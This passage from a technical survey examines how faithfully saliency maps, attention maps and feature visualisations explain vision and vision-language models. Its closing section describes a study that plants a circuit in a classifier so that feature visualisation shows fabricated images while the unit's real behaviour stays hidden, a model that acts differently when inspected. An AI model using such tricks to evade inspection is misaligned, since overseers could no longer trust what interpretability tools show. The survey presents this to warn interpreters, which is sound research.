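If we black out a third of an image and the network's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the black area itself, which resembles nothing in the training data. This distortion can also favour one map over another. Deleting the top pixels of a map with one compact hot region leaves a single hole, whereas a speckled map leaves thousands of scattered dots, which may disrupt the network's filters far more. The speckled map could then get the better deletion score without being more faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists several choices that affect the results: the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether we track confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

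One remedy is to use a better filling. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points to ROAD, a test designed to keep the altered images close to the training data. *Learn to Rank* averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fillings. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses a blurred filling and adds a random ranking as a control, which shows how much of the fall would occur anyway.

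*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). Researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels of every image with the mean colour, train a new network on the altered images, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random pixels were removed. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network has trained on them. In the original ROAR study, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did about as well as a random ranking or worse.

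Arras and colleagues object that the new network is not the one whose decisions the map explains. It may also learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. If a classifier recognises birds by their heads and we delete all the heads, a new network can learn to recognise the birds by their tails and lose little accuracy, even though the map was right to highlight the heads.

For F, ROAR could give a correct map nearly the worst possible score. Suppose every training image has one green and one blue square, in either order, and we delete the two highest-scoring cells from each image. When green is on the left, F's occlusion map highlights both squares, so both are deleted. When blue is on the left, the map is blank, so the two deleted cells are almost always background. A new network can then reach nearly perfect accuracy by checking whether any squares remain.

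### Boxes around objects

Many image collections come with boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the object that the model predicted. A stricter test keeps only the pixels above a threshold and divides the area they share with the box by the total area that they and the box cover.

These tests leave the image and the network unchanged, but they assume that the network should have used the object. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and others that detect sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful map of the second error would highlight the grass and miss every box. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre does well in the pointing game. The overlap score also favours maps that cover the whole object, though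 a network may need only part of it. Draelos and Carin's comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM showed that higher overlap need not mean greater faithfulness.

### High scores without evidence about arrangement

Consider a map that gives equal heat to the green square on the left and the blue square on the right, and none to the background. Whether it is used to explain F or G, it covers both objects exactly, scores a hit in the pointing game, and has a deletion area of 0.008 and an insertion area of 0.977. Scrambling a network trained on either rule would presumably ruin the map.

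A box test measures only where the heat falls, and a deletion test measures only how the classifier's output changes when part of the image is removed. Neither test reverses the order of the squares, so the map's scores are correct for both classifiers, but high scores are not evidence that the order mattered. BagNet, a photograph classifier that ignores the spatial order of its local features, could have maps that score very well on both tests.

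### Images with planted evidence

Arras and colleagues used artificial scenes to try to establish which pixels a saliency map should highlight. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. It pairs them with 39,761 simple questions, such as what the only small cyan sphere is made of, and 100,000 complex ones that include spatial relations. The program that generates each question also records which objects are needed to answer it, so every question has a mask of relevant pixels. The main score, mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside this mask.

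They tested ten explanation methods on a Relation Network, a model that uses the question to compare pairs of image locations. The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average mass accuracy for five of the methods, along with the results of the weight randomisation test.

| Method | Simple questions: the one target object | Complex questions: objects that the question singles out | Weight randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues |
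|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 | not tested directly |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | signs change, outline remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 | no change (fails) |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 | changes (passes) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 | changes (passes) |

The two tests rank the last three methods in opposite orders. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation is too far removed from the actual prediction to allow fine comparisons between methods. Their results give Guided Backpropagation some support. On the simple questions, it placed 0.72 of its relevance on objects of any kind and 0.58 on the target, so the target received about four fifths of the relevance placed on objects. An edge detector could not have singled out the object the question was about. As with the images containing a shape and a digit, the method looks better when there are several objects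 to choose from.

Grad-CAM's score needs a similar caveat. The method's coarse blobs spill over the edges of small objects, and its mass accuracy rose to 0.29 on targets of more than 1,000 pixels. The Relation Network also treats locations differently from one another, which causes errors in Grad-CAM's averaging, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. All the methods' scores are inflated because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each on the benchmark itself. For example, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 with the usual black baseline.

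Planted evidence is what the network should use, but the network may use something else. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, from which a network could work out an object's shape. To check whether this mattered, they looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, with LRP at 0.87.

The complex questions come closest to testing relations. If a question asks for the colour of the object left of the grey cube, the mask contains the cube and the object to its left. A map that highlighted the object on the right instead would score lower, so the benchmark can detect that the wrong object was selected. But the mask only marks pixels, so if the scene contained only one other object, a network that ignored "left of" would still find it and could get the same score. Arras and colleagues also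 excluded counting questions from the results, including any that ask how many objects are left of something, and they give no separate figure for spatial relations. High scores on complex questions therefore show that the maps highlighted the correct objects, but give little evidence of how the network chose them.

Other synthetic benchmarks have less to do with relations. *FunnyBirds* (2023) has 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each made of a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers can remove a part and re-render the bird without leaving a grey hole in the image. Because the benchmark analyses individual parts, it is suited to testing which parts mattered, but not how they fit together.

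In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) created one linear and three non-linear classification tasks with the evidence hidden in noise. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, and gave importance to pixels with no statistical connection to the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses the benchmark, which it describes as 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in which the class determines which tetromino, a figure of four joined squares, appears. Tetrominoes differ only in how their squares are arranged, so arrangement can matter here, but the ground truth is again a list of pixels. This list also describes the data more directly than it describes the network. A network may use a pixel that has no connection to the class to cancel noise elsewhere, and a faithful map would have to highlight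 that pixel even though the benchmark counts it as a false positive.

Some benchmarks test models on position directly, but they evaluate only the answers and not the explanations. Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets*, generated large sets of questions about absolute and relative position and put them to three small vision-language models. The models recognised and counted objects well but struggled with positions. Even when a model gets a position wrong, a saliency map for its answer could still highlight the right objects.

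### Which question the map should answer

Tests disagree partly because their aims are unclear. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have never agreed on what question a saliency map answers. They sort the possible questions by whether they involve a comparison ("why husky?" or "why husky and not shih-tzu?") and by how broad the category is ("why husky?" or "why dog?"). Fur texture, for example, might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

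They propose a deletion test for each of four kinds of question. For "why sports car and not convertible?", let $x_\alpha$ be the image after we black out the top fraction $\alpha$ of the map. The score is the area under

$$f_{\text{convertible}}(x_\alpha) - f_{\text{sports car}}(x_\alpha)$$

as $\alpha$ goes from 10% to 90%. It is high if removing the highlighted pixels makes the model favour the convertible. On ImageNet with a standard residual network, a method called Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) scored 25.07, Grad-CAM 22.64 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. The comparison of a class with the rest of its group gave much lower numbers, 5.38 for IIA. Elisha and colleagues infer that this kind of question is harder to explain, but the two formulas average over different numbers of classes, so the raw scores are not really comparable. They also report that the trends held when they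 replaced black with blur or noise.

IIA, which three of the four authors had helped to develop, came first on all four new scores but third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues take the lower ranking as a sign that CDROP is faulty, partly because IIA's maps look focused. CDROP may well be faulty, but a map's appearance is weak evidence for that, as the edge detector example showed.

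Questions such as "why left of and not right of?" could fit the comparative half of this scheme if the model has an output for each relation. But the proposed scores would still be deletion tests and could not establish that the order mattered.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a whole family of saliency maps, a user cannot reliably infer from a pixel's attribution how the output would respond to changes in that pixel. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley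 values, have both properties.

Suppose, for example, that a model's only input is a single pixel, and its output is 0.2 when the pixel is black and 0.7 at the pixel's actual brightness. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 whether the output is rising or falling at that brightness, so the attribution does not tell us whether a slightly brighter pixel would raise the output.

The theorem extends this to many pixels, under two further assumptions. The baseline has to include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, which a black image usually does. The model also has to be flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the image with a different behaviour further away, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then, for any two local behaviours, there are models that behave in those two ways and have the same attribution. If a user tries to tell them apart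 from the attribution alone, the guaranteed rates of correct decisions satisfy

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed minimum probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed minimum probability of not reporting it when it is absent. For a coin flip, the two add up to 1.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that every map of a trained network is uninformative. Training might favour networks for which attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small convolutional networks on three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME all did about as well as guessing. The experiment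 used single pixels, but people usually read a heatmap by region, so a map could fail this test and still highlight the right part of the image. However, the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, but the paper examines decision trees and linear regression, not image networks.

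According to Bilodeau and colleagues, attributions do identify a linear model correctly, and a gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on altered inputs. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size over 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. A question about arrangement can take far fewer runs to test, because it already specifies the change to make, which for F and G is a single swap.

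## Does an attention map show which parts of the image were used?

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes an image, and these weights set how much each token takes from every other token. They look like more direct evidence than the saliency maps described so far, because they don't have to be estimated with gradients or masks. Many people therefore read an attention map as a record of which parts of the image the model used.

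### From queries and keys to a map

In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight with which token $i$ reads from token $j$ depends on how well $i$'s query matches $j$'s key:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

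Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $o_i$ is the mixture that token $i$ receives. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose a word in a question attends to only two patches, with scaled products of 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

A map of this step would be bright on the first patch, but it would leave out the values, which are what the word receives. If the first patch's value vector has a magnitude of 0.1 and the second's has a magnitude of 2, their contributions have magnitudes of 0.088 and 0.24, so the dim patch contributes nearly three times as much as the bright one.

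The content can also change while the weights stay much the same. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compares a model's attention maps for pairs of medical scans, one without a contrast agent and one with it. It uses pairs where the model answered a question wrongly from the first scan and correctly from the second. The two maps were similar for liver, brain and breast scans. Averaging the maps over heads and words could hide some differences, but the averaged maps didn't show which answer was wrong.

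Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Most attention maps average the weights from these heads. If one head puts all its weight on a green square and another puts all its weight on a blue square, the averaged map gives each square half the weight. A single head that divides its weight evenly between the two squares produces the same map.

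The third omission is the mixing of patch tokens. After the first layer, the token in the top left corner can also carry information from other patches, so a weight on it is not just a weight on the top left of the image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with images of two squares. The experimenters took the image encoder's tokens from an image with the squares in the opposite order and inserted them into the model's processing of the original. Replacing only the tokens at the squares did not reliably change the model's answer about which square was on the left, but also replacing the background tokens in the same vertical strips did. Some of the information about order was therefore in the background tokens. A heatmap with weight there would look like a mistake, even if the model was using those tokens to determine the order.

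*Where To Look?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in several vision-language models. The image tokens that strongly affected the output did not consistently lie on the object the question was about.

### Following the weights through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to correct for this mixing. Each layer adds what a token has read to the vector that the token already had. Rollout treats the two as equal halves and multiplies the layers together:

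$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1$$

$A_\ell$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, with one row for each token that reads. $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the part that stays in place. Take two tokens and two layers:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

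$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & 0.44 \\ 0.32 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the first token attends to itself with a weight of 0.8 and to the second token with a weight of 0.2. Rollout assigns 0.56 to the first patch and 0.44 to the second, because the previous layer had already mixed a lot of information from the second patch into the first token.

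Rollout still ignores the values, and nothing in the formula refers to the output. For a classifier, it gives the same map whether we ask about "cat" or "dog". Chefer, Gur and Wolf added this information in 2021 by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output score $y$ for that weight. The version that Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, builds on takes the positive products, averages them over the $H$ heads and adds them up from layer to layer, starting from $R = I$:

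$$\bar{A}_\ell = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_\ell^h} \odot A_\ell^h\Big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_\ell R$$

Suppose the first token's weights in layer 2 are 0.8 and 0.2, and their gradients are −1 and 1. The products are −0.8 and 0.2. The negative product is dropped, so only the smaller weight counts.

Chefer and colleagues designed the method for a single output, whereas vision-language models write whole sentences. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026) adapts it to selected words of an answer. Shen's method, GLIMPSE, combines the maps for all the words and gives more weight to words the model predicted confidently, to influential attention heads and to deeper layers.

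Shen compared these methods on Qwen2.5-VL with a deletion test, which removed up to 30% of the image patches and averaged the model's remaining confidence in its answer, so lower scores are better. Raw attention scored 0.723, rollout 0.901, Chefer's method 0.896 and GLIMPSE 0.617. Rollout did worse than the raw weights it was supposed to improve, which Shen attributes to noise that builds up over many layers. Applying Chefer's method to only the last twelve layers improved its score to 0.719. Rollout ranked last of the four methods in Shen's test, but not in every comparison. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on another benchmark, and there rollout came sixth on deletion for correctly answered questions, with 0.429 against 0.344 for the best method and 0.459 for the worst.

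The best score in Shen's test, 0.589, came from heatmaps that people had made while answering the same questions. Those people knew nothing about the model's internals. One explanation is that the model depends on the same evidence as people, and GLIMPSE's maps locate that evidence less precisely. The result also means that a map can score very well on this test without containing any information about the model.

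### Outlines, bright spots and borders

Some attention maps are convincing because they look like cut-outs of an object. The best-known examples come from DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer from 2021. Two things plausibly explain these outlines, though this hasn't been established. First, during training, one copy of the network has to match another copy's output for a different crop of the same photograph. It therefore helps if the class token draws on patches whose content appears in most crops, and these tend to belong to the main object. Second, patches on the same object tend to have similar keys, so a query that matches one will match its neighbours, and the weights fall off at the object's edge. An outline suggests that the network groups the object's patches together, but it doesn't show whether a later decision depended on the object's shape.

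Other transformers produce maps with isolated bright spots on blank sky or an empty wall. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues traced these spots to a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors, which the networks seemed to use to store information about the whole image. They added tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch. The registers took over this storage, and the spots largely disappeared.

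Vision-language models have a related problem that starts in the language model. Attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and language models usually put much of the excess on one text token, called an attention sink, regardless of its content. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for image tokens that play the same role in ten models. They counted a token as a visual sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention and lay outside the object that the question asked about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image met this definition, and together they received 66% of the attention on the image.

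These tokens all have a key that points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. Zhang and colleagues tested in four models whether this is why the tokens attract attention. When they removed that direction from the sinks' keys, the sinks' share of the image attention dropped to zero. When they copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91–97% of the image attention. The choice of language model seems to affect the sinks' share more than the choice of image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second.

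The sinks in these four models had small values, like the bright patch in the earlier example. At the layer where they were strongest, they held 29–77% of the image attention but supplied only 3–16% of the attention output. After Zhang and colleagues edited the keys throughout the network, the models gave the same answers as before 94–99% of the time. Most of the sinks' attention went back to the text sink rather than to the object. Even so, the map's brightest token, which had never lain on the object before the edit, now did in 16–72% of images, depending on the model, only because the sinks were no longer brighter than the object.

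A raw map can therefore highlight the wrong region even when the model is using the right one. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to choose a region for Qwen3-VL-8B to view again at higher resolution, the raw map missed the target 78% of the time and the cleaned map 10%. However, deleting sinks from every map would be a mistake. In the Gemma-4 models, most layers cannot attend to the text sink, and the image tokens that serve as sinks instead have values of ordinary size. Removing these tokens changed the output noticeably.

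*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention was misplaced in four vision-language models. Across 1,800 pairs of images and questions, it was concentrated along the border of the image. Concentration was measured by dividing a group of patches' share of the attention by the group's share of all patches, so a border strip with 20% of the patches and 40% of the attention would score 2. People who see a heatmap like this may look for meaning in whatever is at the edge of the photograph.

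### Asking the model about strips of the image

Researchers in language processing had argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions well before these results. Jain and Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that attention weights predict the importance of an input only roughly. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the trained weights aren't meaningless just because other weights are possible. The researchers disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation, which experiments alone can't settle.

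*AnswerMap* (2026) avoids internal weights altogether. Its method cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips and shows each strip to the model on its own, with a question such as whether a truck with the number 14 is present. It then compares the scores $z$ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word:

$$p = \frac{\exp z_{\text{yes}}}{\exp z_{\text{yes}} + \exp z_{\text{no}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

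Cell $(i, j)$ is where row strip $i$ crosses column strip $j$, and its score is the product of the model's scores for the two strips. A row score of 0.9 and a column score of 0.8 give the cell 0.72, while 0.9 and 0.1 give it 0.09. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 questions, whereas occlusion needs 65 runs for the same grid. A variant multiplies the maps from a 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 grid, which also takes 16 questions.

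Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If a sign appears twice, covering either copy may change nothing, so neither gets a high score. The strip method instead measures whether a strip is enough for a "yes", so both copies can score highly. It needs only these two scores from the network, and *AnswerMap* includes maps of the closed model GPT-6-sol, made through its public interface.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B on two kinds of test. The pointing test compares the map with where the model itself points. The experimenters gave the model a phrase that singles out one object in a photograph, asked for the object's coordinates, and calculated the AUC, here the probability that the cell containing that point scores higher on the map than a random cell (chance is 0.5). The deletion tests used questions about text in images (TextVQA) and about objects and relations (GQA) that the model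 had answered correctly. The experimenters replaced the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 × 8 grid with grey and counted how often the answer changed.

| Map | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, 8 × 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Strips, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 combined | 0.853 | 52.3% | not given |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
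| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Two more controls tested whether the wording of the question produced the map. With the model's point held fixed, strips from a blank image gave an AUC of exactly 0.5, and strips from a different image gave 0.475.

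The gap between the strip maps and raw attention is large on both tests, but the 0.380 overstates how badly attention does. That score comes from layer 15, which the experimenters chose after comparing all the layers on 200 images, even though the last layer has a higher AUC, presumably because the average position of the attention followed the model's point better at layer 15. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention reached 0.634 and was the strongest of the competing methods, which does not fit the paper's general claim that attention fails both tests. *AnswerMap* attributes the low scores to sinks but does not test maps with the sinks removed. Zhang and colleagues' edit moved the brightest token onto the object in 41% of images for a Qwen3-VL model of the same size, so removing the sinks might improve attention's scores considerably.

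The pointing test also suits the strip method, because asking whether an object is in a strip is nearly the same as asking where it is. Agreement between the two answers shows that the model is consistent about locations, but not what led to some other answer. The deletion test comes closer to showing that, but the strip method's lead over occlusion in that test is small, at 53.4% against 48.8% in the table and 45.8% against 45.0% in a 30-billion-parameter model. Some answers also change because the image has been disturbed. Among questions that the model still answered correctly with the whole image removed, greying out the map's region changed 22.0% of the answers, while greying out a random region changed 2.4%.

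*AnswerMap* also uses its maps to detect objects that the model wrongly reports seeing. The model said "yes" 4,006 times when asked whether a named object was in an image, and 223 of these objects were absent. The maximum value in the map separated the real objects from the absent ones with an AUC of 0.833, so failing to find the object in any strip is a reasonable warning sign that it is absent.

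### What the strips cannot locate

Multiplying rows by columns loses information about how objects are arranged. Suppose an image has two dogs, one in cell (1,1) and one in cell (2,2), and the question is about dogs. Rows 1 and 2 both contain a dog, and so do columns 1 and 2. If the model gives 0.9 for each of these strips, the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.81 \\ 0.81 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

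The empty cells (1,2) and (2,1) are as bright as the occupied ones. The map would be the same if the dogs were in those two cells instead, so it cannot show whether the dog on the left is the upper or the lower one. *AnswerMap* acknowledges these falsely bright cells. Combining grids of different sizes does not remove them, because the result is still one set of row scores multiplied by one set of column scores.

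A different problem arises when a question relates objects in different strips. For example, an 8 × 8 grid might have a green square in column 2 and a blue square in column 6, both in row 4, and the model might be asked about "a green square to the left of a blue square". Only the strip for row 4 contains both squares. If the model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for that strip and 0.1 for every other strip, each cell in row 4 scores 0.09 and every other cell scores 0.01. The map is an even horizontal bar that doesn't show which columns contain the squares. The bar would disappear if the squares swapped places, so the row strip does test the relation, but only because the question asked about it and both squares were in one strip. If the squares were in different rows and columns, no strip would contain both, and every cell would have the same score.

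### Correct answers and sharp maps

Even if a map located the evidence perfectly, the model could still misinterpret it. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that a sharply focused attention map is a sign of a reliable answer. It measured how spread out the attention was and how many separate clusters it formed in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which are small models by current standards. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with either the spread (−0.012) or the number of clusters (0.001).

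One example is a photograph of a dog in a red collar on a surfboard. PaliGemma's attention was more concentrated than for 85% of the images and formed a single cluster, but the model answered no when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. In 22% of the cases answered correctly, the attention was scattered, often for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

These two measures describe only the shape of a map. A map with all its weight on a sink would count as sharply focused, so the near-zero correlations do not show whether attention to the relevant object is associated with correct answers. The weights do contain some information about correctness. A classifier trained on summary features of the attention predicted correctness only 52–55% of the time, but a larger one, trained on LLaVA's full maps from all 32 layers, reached an AUC of 0.725. Asking the model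 the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed predicted correctness better, with an AUC of 0.784.

Mann and colleagues also found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention can therefore supply information that the answer needs without indicating whether the answer is right. The companion paper, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), draws the same distinction and recommends looking for signs of reliability in the model's internal vectors instead of its attention maps. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often attend to the correct evidence even when the model answers wrongly, and that highlighting this evidence for the model improves its answers.

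### Heads that do locate objects

The strongest case for attention maps comes from selected attention heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies twenty heads that carry most of the attention to the object named in a phrase. In its examples, a map from these heads alone still highlights the object. Disabling them removes the attention to the object, and the model then predicts a box in the wrong place. This is much better evidence than a bright region alone, because the change in the output matches what the heads' map shows.

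*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tests a model with a component that selects relevant image regions. Masking random regions reduced the model's accuracy on questions about small details from 83.8% to 77.7%, while masking the same number of regions chosen from the component's attention map reduced it to 36.5%. This supports using that component's maps to identify which parts of the image the model used, but the result doesn't carry over to maps that average all the heads in an ordinary model.

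Even raw attention weights can reflect the task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with people who either searched scenes for an object or viewed them freely. The locations that Qwen and Gemma gave in their answers matched human eye movements better than maps of their attention weights did, but the weights still reflected the difference between searching and free viewing.

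Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that visual attention is more faithful for some inputs than for others. *AnswerMap* reports that their study found many cases in which no single attended region is necessary. We would expect this when the evidence is redundant, as with the sign that appears twice. Masking one copy at a time would make the attention map look unfaithful, even if the model had read both.

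Changing the attention weights directly avoids this difficulty. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied questions that models answered correctly only when they had extra internal reasoning steps. The experimenters removed those steps and redistributed the models' attention across the image as they answered, keeping the total attention on the image fixed. Some answers became correct, so where the models attended affected their answers. But even ideal attention corrected the answers to only 49–60% of these questions.

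## How are learned features and their arrangement shown?

Saliency maps and attention maps highlight regions of an image but don't identify what the model detected there. Researchers can investigate this by making pictures of what each of the model's features responds to. In convolutional networks, they can also read from the weights how a feature combines simpler ones.

### Three pictures of one feature

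In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the features of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. These features include curve detectors, which respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector is tuned to a different orientation.

One way to show such a feature is an optimised image, also called a feature visualisation. An algorithm starts from random noise and uses gradients to change the pixels step by step, looking for the image

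$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big[a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that discourages unnatural-looking noise. For a curve detector, the result is a picture of curves. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because the algorithm put everything in the picture there to make the feature fire more.

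To find top-activating examples, researchers run the network on a large collection of existing images and keep those on which the feature fires most strongly. For the curve detectors, these images reliably contain curves in the expected orientation. Olah and colleagues also looked at images that excited the detectors moderately, and generally found less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. These weaker activations matter because some units respond to several unrelated things, and a handful of top images might show only one of them. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

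The third picture, the activation map, shows how strongly the feature fires at each cell of the grid for one image.

| Picture | Position | Size | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image | Usually meaningless, because the pattern repeats across the picture | The size at which the pattern excites the feature most | Only what increases the activation |
| Top-activating examples | Where the pattern occurs in real images | The range of sizes in real images | Everything around the pattern, whether or not it matters |
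| Activation map | Where the feature fires in one image | Its extent, in grid cells | Visible in the image underneath, but the map doesn't show what matters |

The arrangement of parts in an optimised image can be misleading. InceptionV1 has a feature that responds to dogs' heads in any pose, and Olah and colleagues describe the geometry of its optimised image as impossible, though very informative about what the feature detects. The image can therefore help identify the parts without showing how they must fit together.

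Choosing example images by hand can also mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. They found one that activated on pictures of Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. If they had looked only at the Brazilian pictures, they could have misnamed the feature.

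### Optimised images compared with photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well optimised images help people predict a feature's behaviour. Participants saw either optimised images or natural images that strongly activated one feature map of a convolutional network. They then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. With optimised images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural images helped significantly more, and participants who saw them were faster and more confident. The advantage of natural images held in most layers, and for both experts and lay people. With a single optimised image as a reference, accuracy was 65%, again lower than with a single natural image.

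Natural images have an advantage in a task like this, because people can match them to the new images by their general appearance, including background that doesn't affect the feature. The task also doesn't require people to understand arrangement. Someone could correctly choose a photograph of a car without knowing whether the feature depends on the wheels being below the windows.

### Optimised images that hide what a feature does

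Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can alter a network can make its optimised images show almost anything. In the last layer of InceptionV1, they replaced a unit that responds to feathers with a small circuit. Let $p$ be the activation of the original feather unit and $q$ that of a donut unit. A detector outputs $e = 1$ if the input is a natural image and $e = 0$ if it is an image being optimised. With a large constant $k$, the replacement's activation can be written as

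$$\max(0,\ q - ke) + \max\big(0,\ p - k(1-e)\big)$$

If $k = 100$ and a photograph has $p = 8$ and $q = 1$, the first term is $\max(0, -99) = 0$ and the second is 8, so the unit behaves exactly like the feather unit. During optimisation $e$ is 0, so the first term is $q$ and the second is 0. The algorithm can then increase the activation only by adding donuts, so it draws a donut even though the unit responds to feathers in every photograph.

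The detector's task is easy because an optimised image starts as noise and never comes to resemble a photograph, and the detector was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they made the optimised images show the Mona Lisa.

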